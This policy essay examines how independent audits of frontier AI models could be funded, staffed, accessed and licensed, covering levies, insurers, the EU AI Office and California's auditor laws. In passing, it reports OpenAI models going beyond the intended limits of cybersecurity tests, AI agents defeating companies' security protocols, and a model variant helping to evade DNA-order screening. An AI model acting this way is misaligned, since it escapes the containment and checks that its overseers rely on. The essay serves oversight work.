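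Deciding what to tax is harder. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about $400 billion in revenue in 2025, mostly from advertising, so a 0.1% levy on all revenue would cost it far more than OpenAI and Anthropic put together. A levy on profits would be worse, because OpenAI has lost billions of dollars a year and would pay nothing. This has already happened in the EU, which caps the fee that large platforms pay for supervision under the Digital Services Act at 0.05% of their worldwide net income. Platforms that made a loss have paid no fee. Taxing spending on AI development would avoid both problems, and the FRONTIER Act already uses such spending to decide which companies it covers.

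Whoever runs the fund becomes the evaluators' most important customer. If its managers cared only about biological weapons, evaluators would soon neglect everything else, and an evaluator that criticised the fund might get less work. The managers could reduce this risk by assigning some of the work by lottery among qualified evaluators and publishing their reasons for how they assign the rest.

A fund also can't force a developer to give auditors access, so developers that join would have to promise to admit any auditor the fund sends. They could object on specific grounds, such as a security risk, and the fund could publish how often each developer objected.

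### Donors

Philanthropy already pays for much of the independent work in the field. AVERI, Miles Brundage's institute, had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million when it launched, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Donors can act faster than a legislature and fund work that neither developers nor governments want. But they can't make a developer accept an evaluator, so the developer still chooses who evaluates it.

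Donors have interests too. AVERI's supporters include employees of leading AI companies, some of whom presumably own shares in their employers, and the AI Underwriting Company, which would gain if insurers began to demand audits. Kevin Bass, who writes a Substack newsletter, made a similar complaint about METR in September 2026, alleging that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, indirectly supports it through foundations that benefit from his stake in Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* did not verify the claim. Moskovitz says his Anthropic shares are all in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit.

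METR's critical reviews of Anthropic are evidence that METR's donors haven't bought leniency. Still, an evaluator with many donors is easier to trust than one with a few, and a donor who owns Anthropic shares could remove the doubt about leniency by selling the shares or letting others fund evaluators.

### Government institutes

A government can also employ the evaluators itself. Stein and colleagues examined nine auditing systems, mostly American, in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where accidents could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and checking a company's claims was expensive. Frontier AI has all these features. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to take part directly in the most critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's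 internal workings. Under public supervision, private auditors could handle governance and security audits, as well as tests that need only a model's answers.

The study describes how other industries divide the work, but it did not measure how well the nine systems performed, so it does not show whether the division makes anyone safer. Its estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff is also rough. Even so, the United States is far below it. At $300,000 per employee, CAISI's budget would pay for about 33 people. According to Mint's opinion column *AI oversight*, Britain's AISI has more than 100 technical staff and is the best-funded agency of its kind.

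A public institute depends on ministers for continued funding. President Trump has called fears about AI a hoax. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that his administration reorganised CAISI, and that industry sources told The New York Times it had "sidelined" the agency. At the time, the White House was considering a review of new models under the National Security Agency and other security officials. Hatheway argues that intelligence staff working under the influence of large technology companies would be no more independent than the companies' own executives. Such a review might also concentrate on hacking and weapons and neglect harms that matter less to a security agency.

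A levy doesn't fully protect an institute from politics. Fees from listed companies and brokers fund the public body that inspects American financial auditors, but the House of Representatives still voted in 2025 to abolish it. The clause failed in the Senate on a procedural point. Fixed terms for an institute's leaders and a duty to publish its findings would help by making it harder for ministers to suppress a report. Several governments could also test the same AI model, since some institutes, such as Britain's AISI, are less exposed to pressure from Washington than CAISI is.

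### Insurers that commission the audits

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes in an essay for AI Frontiers that the law require frontier developers to carry liability insurance, as most US states require of drivers. The insurer would choose who evaluates the developer, and would lose money if the evaluator was wrong. It could use its own experts or hire an independent evaluator before setting the premium. It would keep monitoring the developer during the policy, and a major new training run or the public release of a model's weights would lead it to reassess the risk. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, but would not need to judge whether a model is safe.

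Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation that began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers. The insurers wanted honest tests of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers pay for the tests today, but he argues that this is safe only because the manufacturers' customers bear most of the risk themselves, which the customers of frontier AI developers do not.

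The developer would still choose its insurer, and would prefer an undemanding one. But an insurer that lowers its standards to win a client takes on the cost of the client's accidents, whereas a lenient auditor may never pay for its mistakes. This discourages leniency only if the insurer has enough capital to cover large claims. An insurer with little capital could sell cheap policies, collect the premiums and go bankrupt after the first large claim.

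Insurers also have little to base a price on. Cyber insurance had the same problem, because most companies didn't have to report attacks and kept them quiet. LawAI, a legal think tank, explains that insurers therefore began by covering mainly data breaches, which state laws did require companies to report. That market took about 20 years to mature, and it never developed a way to verify what customers said about their security, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. If AI insurance followed the same course, premiums would rise and fall with insurance claims, but few insurers would commission a serious audit.

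Weil replies that insurers covered satellites before any satellite had been lost, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. They can set a high price when they know little and lower it for developers that give evaluators access. This is a fair reply for modest losses, but some insurers would rather avoid AI risks. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked US regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. If insurance were compulsory and no insurer would sell it, the requirement would in effect ban frontier development, unless the government sold the insurance itself. This would be less likely if a duty to report incidents began well before the duty to insure.

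A deeper problem is that insurers have too little incentive to prevent the largest accidents, because their liability stops at the policy limit. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion, and there is a 2% chance each year of an accident that costs the full amount. The insurer expects to pay $20 million a year, so an audit that halves the risk is worth $10 million a year to it. Now add a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's share is only $1 million, so it would rationally spend no more than that each year to prevent the catastrophe.

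Weil accepts that an insurer has no more at stake in such a disaster than a paid auditor does. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight of extreme risks. He also expects better security and containment to reduce both large and small risks. That is probably true for a model that breaks out of a test environment. It is less obvious for a model that helps someone design a pathogen, because years of ordinary insurance claims might never involve biology.

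Another option is to make every frontier developer liable for a share of any catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators are for each other's accidents. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that developers might then insure each other through a mutual, as many of the largest US law firms do. Each developer would want strict audits of the others, since it would help pay for their failures. The mutual would need outside evaluators, because no developer would let a rival's staff inspect its training methods. The members might still agree to lenient audits, particularly if they all used the same risky methods and none wanted to be the first to stop.

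Developers could also raise money for a disaster in advance by selling catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their investment if a defined disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover before they license a developer. The money would sit in a separate account, so the developer's bankruptcy wouldn't wipe it out. But buyers would need someone to estimate the chance of a disaster to price the bond. If the developer chose and paid that person, they would have the same conflict of interest that damaged mortgage ratings.

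## What keeps new evaluators out of the market?

Suppose eight researchers leave their jobs to start an organisation that audits frontier models. They could register it in a week, but publishing a first audit could easily take more than a year. They would need computing power, a secure place to work, insurance, a developer's permission, and readers who believed their findings. Money can buy some of these, but not permission, which developers mostly give to evaluators they already know.

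### Staff and funding

The experts new evaluators need are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialist non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people who work full time on frontier AI. Many other candidates work for developers, which pay far more. OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal, while Britain's AISI has advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 a year. AISI has still hired more than 100 technical staff, so some experts will accept less money for this work. But AISI can offer early access to unreleased models, which a start-up can't. Paying eight people $300,000 each would cost $2.4 million a year. Matching OpenAI's average stock award for all eight would cost $12 million, nearly as much as METR received in contributions in 2024.

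Independence rules make hiring harder still. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave an AI company usually can't sell their shares until some time later. Under AEF-1's rule on shareholdings, a recruit from OpenAI might have to stay out of OpenAI audits even if she wants to sell. An established evaluator such as METR can assign someone else. But if a new evaluator consists of eight founders and four came from OpenAI, half the organisation would be unavailable for one of its most obvious first clients.

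A new evaluator also needs funding before its first audit. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need "a viable business model". A commercial newcomer would compete with METR and Transluce, which are better known and charge developers nothing, while a non-profit would ask the same donors for money.

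### Computing costs and rate limits

Evaluators rarely publish what an evaluation costs, but we can make a rough estimate. In October 2025, a Princeton-led team reported running AI agents 21,730 times, across nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000, or $1.84 a run. Safety tests can need many more runs because the behaviour they look for may be rare. If a model misbehaves once in every 1,000 runs, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Doing this for 200 scenarios takes 600,000 runs, which would cost $1.1 million at the Princeton team's average cost per run.

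Labour costs about as much. If an embedded evaluator costs $500,000 a year, as assumed earlier for the levy, Apollo's team of six would cost $1 million for its four months at OpenAI. A thorough evaluation in 2026 could therefore cost one or two million dollars, and a newcomer without free tokens would have to pay for its own computing.

Even with enough money, a new evaluator might not be able to finish its runs. Developers limit how many requests a customer can send per minute, and Brundage and colleagues complain that these rate limits can be "crushingly low". If each run took one request, 600,000 runs would take 200 hours, or more than eight days, at 50 requests a minute, and 20 hours at 500. Agents usually need many requests per run, so the real times would be longer.

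Brundage and colleagues also describe software faults that appear only after hours of testing, and developers that silently switch to a weaker version of a model when their servers are busy. An evaluator with no contact at the company to ask about such problems may not realise that it tested the wrong model.

Limited access can also make each test more expensive. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) explains that an evaluator that can see these probabilities can calculate some results directly instead of running the same test repeatedly. But the probabilities can also help an outsider work out a model's size and design, so developers have a sensible reason not to show them to strangers.

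### Permission and notice

Developers give evaluators little time before a release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model but got four, so it reduced the scope of its work.

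Access improved in late 2026. For a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio had 15 weekdays between first access and its final report, although it received the versions intended for launch only a week before the end. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes why the deeper access mattered. OpenAI supplied several variants, including one with separate biology filters switched off. An early variant of this kind refused only 2.1% of test requests for help evading the safety screening of DNA orders, whereas earlier models had refused them all. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with all safeguards on had refused throughout, so an evaluator with only ordinary customer access would have missed the weakness.

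| Evaluation | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | 1 week |
| SecureBio on OpenAI's Astra, 2026 | 4 business days |
| SecureBio on GPT-6.2 Astra, autumn 2026 | 15 weekdays |
| Transluce at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | 6 weeks |
| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | 4 months |
| EU Code of Practice, most evaluations | at least 20 business days |

Short notice hurts newcomers most. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies what AI models can do, told NPR that evaluators often learn they can test a model just 10 to 14 days before its public release. An evaluator that already has a contract and a set of tests can start the same day, but a newcomer that needs a month to negotiate its first contract can't start before the release. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new tests, so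 a group with an original idea but no finished software has little chance to try it.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues wrote that evaluators rarely, if ever, saw a model's internals or even basic documents about its training. By October METR had staff working inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems. But nearly all the deeper access went to organisations that developers already knew, or to Accenture. The closest to a newcomer was Goodfire, founded in 2024, which had a rare technical skill and wealthy investors. So the best evaluators have much more access than they did in January, and the eight researchers are further behind them.

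Social ties probably also favour established evaluators. According to NPR, METR disclosed that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some employees of AI developers. Someone who works there may hear about a project long before a group in Nairobi or Warsaw does. The eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum are all in the United States or Britain.

### Security, legal risk and insurance

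A developer that lets outsiders test an unreleased model needs to know that they won't leak it or lose control of it. An evaluator spends about as much on meeting these security requirements with one client as with six. If a locked room, monitored computers and a security manager cost $600,000 a year, that is $100,000 per client for an evaluator with six clients and $600,000 for a newcomer with one.

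These requirements became stricter in 2026. In August, OpenAI disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests at two outside partners, AISI and Irregular. It announced a review of how it agrees on the scope of such tests with testers, how they isolate and monitor the models, and how quickly it hears about incidents. The review was a reasonable response, but both partners were established evaluators, so OpenAI would learn more from inspecting an evaluator's controls than from considering its reputation.

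A developer can provide some of the security that evaluators need. OpenAI planned to give outside testers of Astra guidance and security measures for the riskier tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This would save an invited newcomer money, but Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* reports that the invitation was for government agencies and "select" AI safety organisations.

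The eight researchers could test public models without an invitation, but they might break the developers' terms of service. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that leading companies' terms prohibited much safety research, including attempts to get around a model's safeguards. None of the seven developers it reviewed fully protected outside researchers, who risked account suspension or even legal action. A newcomer could lose months of work to a suspension that a well-known evaluator can probably reverse with a phone call.

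The need for insurance also favours large firms. If an evaluator with $5 million in the bank leaks a training method worth $500 million, it can't fully compensate the developer, even if its contract requires it to. If a test damages someone else's computers, their owner may sue too. Accenture could pay a large claim from its own resources, but a small evaluator needs insurance against both risks, and some insurers are trying to limit their cover for AI.

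### The first report

If the researchers overcome all this and Anthropic invites them in, it would have the right to approve their reports, which it doesn't have over METR's. According to Reuters, Anthropic says that newcomers still have to learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. Some extra checking makes sense, because a newcomer is more likely to misread a test or publish a secret by accident.

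When developers must approve reports before publication, new evaluators find it harder to build a reputation. Suppose a new evaluator completes ten audits and finds serious faults in four. If developers allow all six clean reports but block two of the critical ones, readers see eight reports, only two of them critical. The evaluator found serious faults in 40% of its audits but appears to have found them in only 25%. Readers who know about the approval rule may also doubt the clean reports. Anthropic isn't known to have blocked a critical report, but a new evaluator can't prove that its report would have read the same without the rule.

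A new group can earn some reputation without permission. It can download an open-weight model and test it on its own computers for as long as it likes, as METR did with DeepSeek and Qwen models. This avoids rate limits and secret changes to the model. The group can also comment on a developer's documents. According to Brundage and colleagues, OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its risk assessment of gpt-oss, an open-weight model, and let them read earlier drafts. This takes much less computing power than testing a model. Both kinds of work would give a developer something to judge the group by, though they wouldn't prove that it could audit a company's internal practices.

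### Legal protection and standard contracts

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish researchers who test a product in good faith and follow agreed rules. *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (Freedom to Tinker, 2024) reports that speakers at an October 2024 workshop called for one in AI. Software security already has them. The US Defense Department has invited outsiders to report flaws in its public systems since 2016. It doesn't pay for reports, but it promises not to take legal action against people who follow its rules. By March 2024 it had received 50,000 reports, many from people who would never have won a Pentagon contract. This is good evidence that legal permission alone can attract new testers.

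AI safety research might attract fewer researchers than website security does, since it is harder to show that a model has a dangerous tendency than that a website has a security flaw. Brundage and colleagues would give legal protection only to researchers who follow established good practice, so that the law doesn't excuse recklessness. They also point out that some tests work only if the tester gets no special treatment. For example, to learn whether a developer notices a user who splits a harmful project between several accounts, an evaluator has to behave like that user, so legal protection helps more than an invitation from the developer would.

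Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice already promise to give some outside evaluators free access after a model's release, publish the criteria for choosing them, and not retaliate against those who follow the rules. The Code also requires outside testing before release in many cases, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes. One way the Code suggests finding evaluators is a public call lasting 20 business days, which would give unknown groups a chance to apply that they wouldn't have if a developer privately emailed METR.

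Standard contracts would help shorten the month of negotiation. Developers and evaluators almost always negotiate their terms privately and case by case, according to Brundage and colleagues, so a newcomer can't find out what terms METR accepted. Charnock and colleagues expect common standards to shorten these talks. A model contract could set the testing period, rate limits, ownership of the tests, redactions and a cap on the evaluator's liability for leaks, leaving only the details of the project to negotiate.

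AEF-1 is the closest thing to a contract so far. This standard says that independent evaluations often need at least 20 business days. OpenAI still gave SecureBio only four, which readers know because SecureBio reported against the standard. SecureBio's next assessment lasted much longer, though nobody knows whether the publicity was the reason.

### A legal right of access

A newcomer with a legal right of access to a developer's models would not need the developer's goodwill. The EU has created such a right, but gave it to the European Commission. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check the developer's compliance with the Act when it lacks the information to judge this. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can fine a developer that refuses access.

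The detailed rules, which took effect on 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), deal with many of the practical obstacles. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand source code, model weights and everything an employee can reach. It can set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection, which would end the problem of rate limits. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the tests.

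The Commission's process for choosing experts is unusually friendly to newcomers. It normally issues an open call and can keep a standing list of those who qualify. When judging independence, it must consider any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier evaluations for the Commission. Unlike METR and Apollo, a new group would have no such contracts to explain. The experts need proper security, but the regulation lets them rely on protocols that they "have access to", so a small group could presumably use a university's secure laboratory.

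A legal right can take years to enforce. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to public data from large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over this duty, and fined it €120 million in December 2025. A new evaluator with a year's funding couldn't wait that long. The Commission would also have to use its power regularly to support a new organisation, and it may reserve that power for emergencies.

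### Shared laboratories and private tests

Evaluators could spread the cost of security by sharing a secure laboratory. The US Census Bureau and its partners already run more than 30 research data centres, where approved outsiders work with confidential records about companies and households. Officials vet each researcher and check the results before they leave the building, so a small university doesn't need its own secure facility. Approval can take many months, which would be far too slow before a model release, so a shared laboratory for AI evaluation would have to vet people in advance.

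*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, March 2025) described on-site testing as the preferred format but unfeasible at the time. Anthropic and OpenAI have since made it work for a few evaluators. If the developer owns the site, though, the evaluator still depends on it for access, and the developer may be able to watch the tests. A university or a government institute would be a better host.

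Evaluators, like developers, have information they want to keep private. Bucknall and colleagues define a privacy problem as a case where the developer wants to hide something the evaluator needs to know. The problem is mutual if the evaluator also wants to hide something the developer needs to know. For example, an evaluator may need access to a model without safeguards, while the developer wants to log every request in case someone misuses the model. That log would contain the questions the evaluator wants to keep private.

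Having a developer train on its test questions hurts a newcomer more than an established evaluator, because one good set of questions may be the newcomer's main asset. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers often refuse to promise not to train on the tests they see, and a model that has trained on the questions can pass without being any safer. Encryption and secure hardware can hide the questions from the developer and the model from the evaluator, as in AVERI's test of Gemini. But Charnock and colleagues warn that these tools are still inefficient for very large computations, and that secure hardware currently requires everyone to be online at the same time. The tools suit a fixed list of questions much better than a four-month investigation.

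### Public grants

Britain has the most explicit government plan for creating new auditors. In September 2025 its technology department published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance, which identified weak quality standards, a shortage of skills, limited access to information and too little innovation as barriers. The department promised to bring together experts and industry bodies to write a code of ethics, a skills framework for auditors, and guidance on what information companies should give them. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods and planned to take the first applications in spring 2026.

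The diagnosis is good, but the roadmap is aimed mainly at the broad market of 524 firms. The whole fund would pay for perhaps a dozen evaluations on the scale of Apollo's at OpenAI, and a grant can't make OpenAI give evaluators access. Guidance on access to information could help more than the money if developers followed it.

Governments can also lower everyone's costs by giving tools away. In 2024 AISI released Inspect, free software for running evaluations. METR had built its own system, Vivaria, but later moved towards Inspect. That move suggests the eight researchers could save months of programming by starting with Inspect.

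### Working under an established auditor

A new group can join someone else's audit before leading its own. The lead auditor would have the contract, insurance and secure facilities, while the newcomer would handle one part, such as testing the model in Arabic or checking its effect on power stations. Redwood Research, better known for its research than for audits, gained experience inside OpenAI by working with METR on the Hugging Face investigation.

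A public body can lead in the same way. When the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, selected Scale AI as an evaluator, they planned to design tests together, which Scale would run, according to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. A developer of any size could take the tests once and share the results with institutes in several countries. But four months later, Meta bought a stake in Scale. A government that uses private testers should train several, so that one sale doesn't leave it without an independent partner.

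A newcomer that subcontracts may come to depend on METR instead of on a developer. If the lead auditor publishes everything under its own name, the newcomer gains experience but no reputation. The newcomer should therefore sign its own part of the report and be free to say where it disagrees. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to let evaluators publish how their conclusions differ. An unknown group that found a real fault METR had missed would soon become known.

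### Which barriers should stay?

Some of these barriers prevent leaks, accidents or bad audits, and removing them to attract more evaluators would be a mistake. Most could be made less burdensome for newcomers and still prevent these problems.

| Barrier | What it protects | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Security requirements | Models, secrets and other people's computers | Keep, but inspect the controls and let small evaluators share a laboratory |
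| Ban on evaluators with shares in the developer | Independence | Keep, and let recruits sell their shares early |
| Proof of competence | Readers of the audit | Keep, and accept tests on open-weight or deliberately flawed models |
| Insurance | Developers and bystanders | Keep, with a limit on what a small evaluator can owe |
| Terms that forbid safety testing | The public, from misuse | Keep for ordinary users, exempt good-faith researchers |
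| Low rate limits | The developer's computing capacity | Raise for evaluators |
| Approval of newcomers' reports | Secrets and accuracy, but also the developer's image | Replace with the redaction rules that apply to METR |
| Notice of 10 to 14 days | The release date | End |
| Private, individually negotiated contracts | Mostly the developer's bargaining power | Publish a standard version |

The rule that Anthropic must approve an evaluator's reports is the hardest case, because Anthropic can't know how careful a new evaluator will be. But narrow redaction rights already protect its secrets, and it can correct factual errors by commenting on a draft. If Anthropic still wants approval, it could require it only for an evaluator's first report and let the evaluator say publicly whether Anthropic asked for changes beyond those redactions and corrections.

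Longer notice would probably help new evaluators the most, with the fewest drawbacks. If developers announced each round of testing a month ahead and then allowed 20 business days, new evaluators would have time to sign a contract and adapt their tests. A developer that fears falling behind its rivals will resist this, since a month is a long time in this industry. It could reduce the delay by sharing an earlier version of the model, although the evaluator would then have to repeat some tests on the final one.

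## Who should decide which auditors may practise?

For now, developers decide, because anyone may call themselves an AI auditor and each developer chooses which auditors to admit. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies will apply their own criteria, since California doesn't have to publish its criteria for approving auditors until 2027 and Congress hasn't passed any.

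A government that takes over this decision has to choose how strict to make the requirements for auditors. Loose requirements let in lenient auditors, while strict ones protect the first few organisations that meet them from competition and may leave too few auditors to do the work.

Suppose 20 organisations want to audit frontier models, half of them careful and half lenient. All ten careful ones and six of the lenient ones would pass an easy entry test, while only four careful ones and one lenient one would pass a hard test. The hard test raises the share of careful auditors from 63% to 80%. But if five developers each need two auditors, and each auditor has time for only one job, the hard test leaves five of the ten jobs unfilled.

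The hard test also protects less against lenient audits than the percentages suggest. A developer that wants an easy audit needs only one lenient auditor, and one still passed the hard test. If someone else assigned auditors at random, that developer would have only a small chance of getting the lenient one. A harder test is therefore more useful when developers can't choose their own auditors.

Licence holders also tend to favour strict entry requirements. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2013 that licensed American workers earned about 18% more than similar workers without a licence. A 2015 White House review of 12 studies of stricter licensing found that only two linked it to better quality. Those studies were about occupations such as dentistry and teaching, and customers may need more help judging an AI auditor. But the first licensed auditors will have the same financial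 reason to want few rivals.

### Registration, accreditation, licensing and inspection

Registration puts auditors on a public list. The government can then see who is practising and remove anyone who misbehaves, but registration alone is not evidence of skill.

In accreditation, an outside body checks an organisation's staff, methods and records against a published standard, as Britain's national accreditation body, UKAS, does for testing laboratories. An organisation without accreditation can usually still work, though some customers and laws require it. A licence is compulsory, so a government can stop an auditor from practising by withdrawing its licence.

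All three judge auditors mainly by what the auditors submit about themselves, such as staff lists, procedures and conflict-of-interest policies. A lenient auditor can have excellent procedures, but its leniency shows up in its reports, so someone has to inspect finished audits to find it.

Most of the AI laws and bills concentrate on entry.

| Scheme | Control over auditors | Must developers hire one? | Status in early December 2026 |
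|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Compulsory registration | No | Law, unregistered audits banned from 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Optional IVO status | No | Law, criteria due by 1 May 2027 |
| California's November recommendations | Licence | Yes | Proposal |
| Connecticut pilot | State approval of up to five IVOs | Apparently not | Law |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audits | No licence, but "demonstrated competence" | Yes | Bill |
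| FRONTIER Act, IVOs | Federal licence | Yes, the largest | Bill |

### California's two tiers

AB 1405 covers anyone who audits a company's compliance with California's AI laws. According to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor will pay an annual fee, receive a registration number and show that number in its advertising. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state's Government Operations Agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Auditors must also keep their reports for at least ten years.

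According to Mondaq, applicants have to list any certifications they hold, but the law doesn't seem to require any. An incompetent firm could therefore register if its paperwork is in order. A different authority, the California Board of Accountancy, would investigate complaints against accountants.

SB 813 adds a voluntary tier. An auditor that wants to call itself an IVO must show the agency its methods and its staff's expertise. The agency can suspend or end that status for conflicts of interest, poor records, false statements or cybersecurity lapses. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) also requires the agency to set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and safety experts. The engineers know which tests are worth running, but they would also help decide who is qualified to examine their employers.

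Developers gain little by hiring an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An early draft of SB 813 would have given certified developers a full defence, and a later one would have presumed that they had taken reasonable care. Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026 without either protection, although AI Frontiers describes it as having failed. Removing the protections makes IVO status less valuable to auditors, so fewer may apply, but it also gives developers less reason to look for a lenient IVO.

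Nine days after signing both laws, Newsom brought their deadlines forward in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order mentions apparent attempts to use AI to create biological weapons, and AI agents that worked to defeat companies' security protocols. The agency must now publish its IVO criteria by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028, and do the main work on the register by 1 December 2027 instead of 1 January 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. (Mondaq's article gives 1 May for the register in one place but 1 December in its list of deadlines.) The ban on unregistered audits still begins in 2029, so registration could be open but optional for about a year.

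The order also called for recommendations by 16 November on stronger rules. The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, bears that date, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and Newsom released it two days later. Under the report's plan, the state would set basic safety standards, and licensed IVOs would turn these into tests, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. Gillian Hadfield, who with Jack Clark had proposed licensed private regulators for AI, was one of four outside experts who advised on the report, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

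The report recommends that California be able to revoke the licence of an auditor that loses its independence or expertise, and that the state consider having officials assign auditors to developers. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that evaluators were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Having officials assign auditors would relieve some of that pressure, which licensing alone would not do.

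A stranger recommendation is to fund CalCompute, a public computing service, with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. This would add more to the price of a thorough audit than to that of a quick one. It would also increase the price advantage that an unpaid evaluator such as METR has over a commercial newcomer. A levy on developers' spending would raise the money without taxing the audits that the state wants more of.

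None of this is binding yet. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom had drafted legislation by late November and wanted it passed before he left office. The legislature returns on 7 December. Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through. Wiblin supports the plan and thinks Congress is unlikely to override it. The FRONTIER Act would override it if passed in its present form, because it would bar new state auditing rules.

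### Connecticut's limit of five

Connecticut passed its pilot in the spring of 2026 as part of a broader AI law. The state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs, AI Frontiers reports.

A limit makes sense in a pilot because a small department can watch five organisations more closely than 50. But like high entry standards, it also protects approved organisations from competition. If five mediocre organisations apply first, a better sixth applicant has to wait for one of them to leave. Connecticut could avoid this by approving organisations for short terms and making them compete again for each place.

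### Federal licences and the GAO's report

The FRONTIER Act would treat its two kinds of auditor very differently. A compliance auditor would not need a licence, but it would need "demonstrated competence", which includes experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. The developer would judge that competence when it hired the auditor. A consultancy might meet the experience requirement by engaging one suitable expert.

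An IVO would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Its application would describe its tests, how it would keep them up to date and check a developer's repairs, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives would require the Under Secretary to find every element of this plan adequate to ensure acceptable control of catastrophic risk. Nobody can show that any test in use today meets that standard, so the Under Secretary might license no one without reading "adequate" generously.

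The bill has a safeguard against the first outcome. The largest developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the department first licensed one that had room for a client. But the year would start for all of them with that one licence. Suppose five developers need an IVO and the first one licensed can handle two. If no other IVO qualifies within the year, three developers can't comply, and each could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The Under Secretary would then face great pressure to license whoever applied next. Congress could fix this by starting the year only when the licensed IVOs together had room for every developer the duty covers.

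The bill also requires the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan proves misleading, if it departs seriously from that plan, if it loses its independence, or if new technology makes its methods obsolete. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if a model the IVO verified turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer had failed to correct it adequately.

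This penalty may be too severe to be a credible threat. With only two or three IVOs in business, an official would hesitate to close one, much as prosecutors apparently hesitated to indict KPMG. Regulations could add milder corrective measures, but the bill's own fines for breaking the verification rules apply only to developers.

Every year the GAO, Congress's investigative office, would report on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity to meet demand and the barriers to entry. This is a good idea, since Congress would otherwise hear about a shortage mainly from developers, which might exaggerate it, and from licence holders, which might deny it. The first report would be due a year after the bill became law, but the Commerce Department could spend up to half of that year writing the licensing rules, so the GAO might have few or no IVOs to count.

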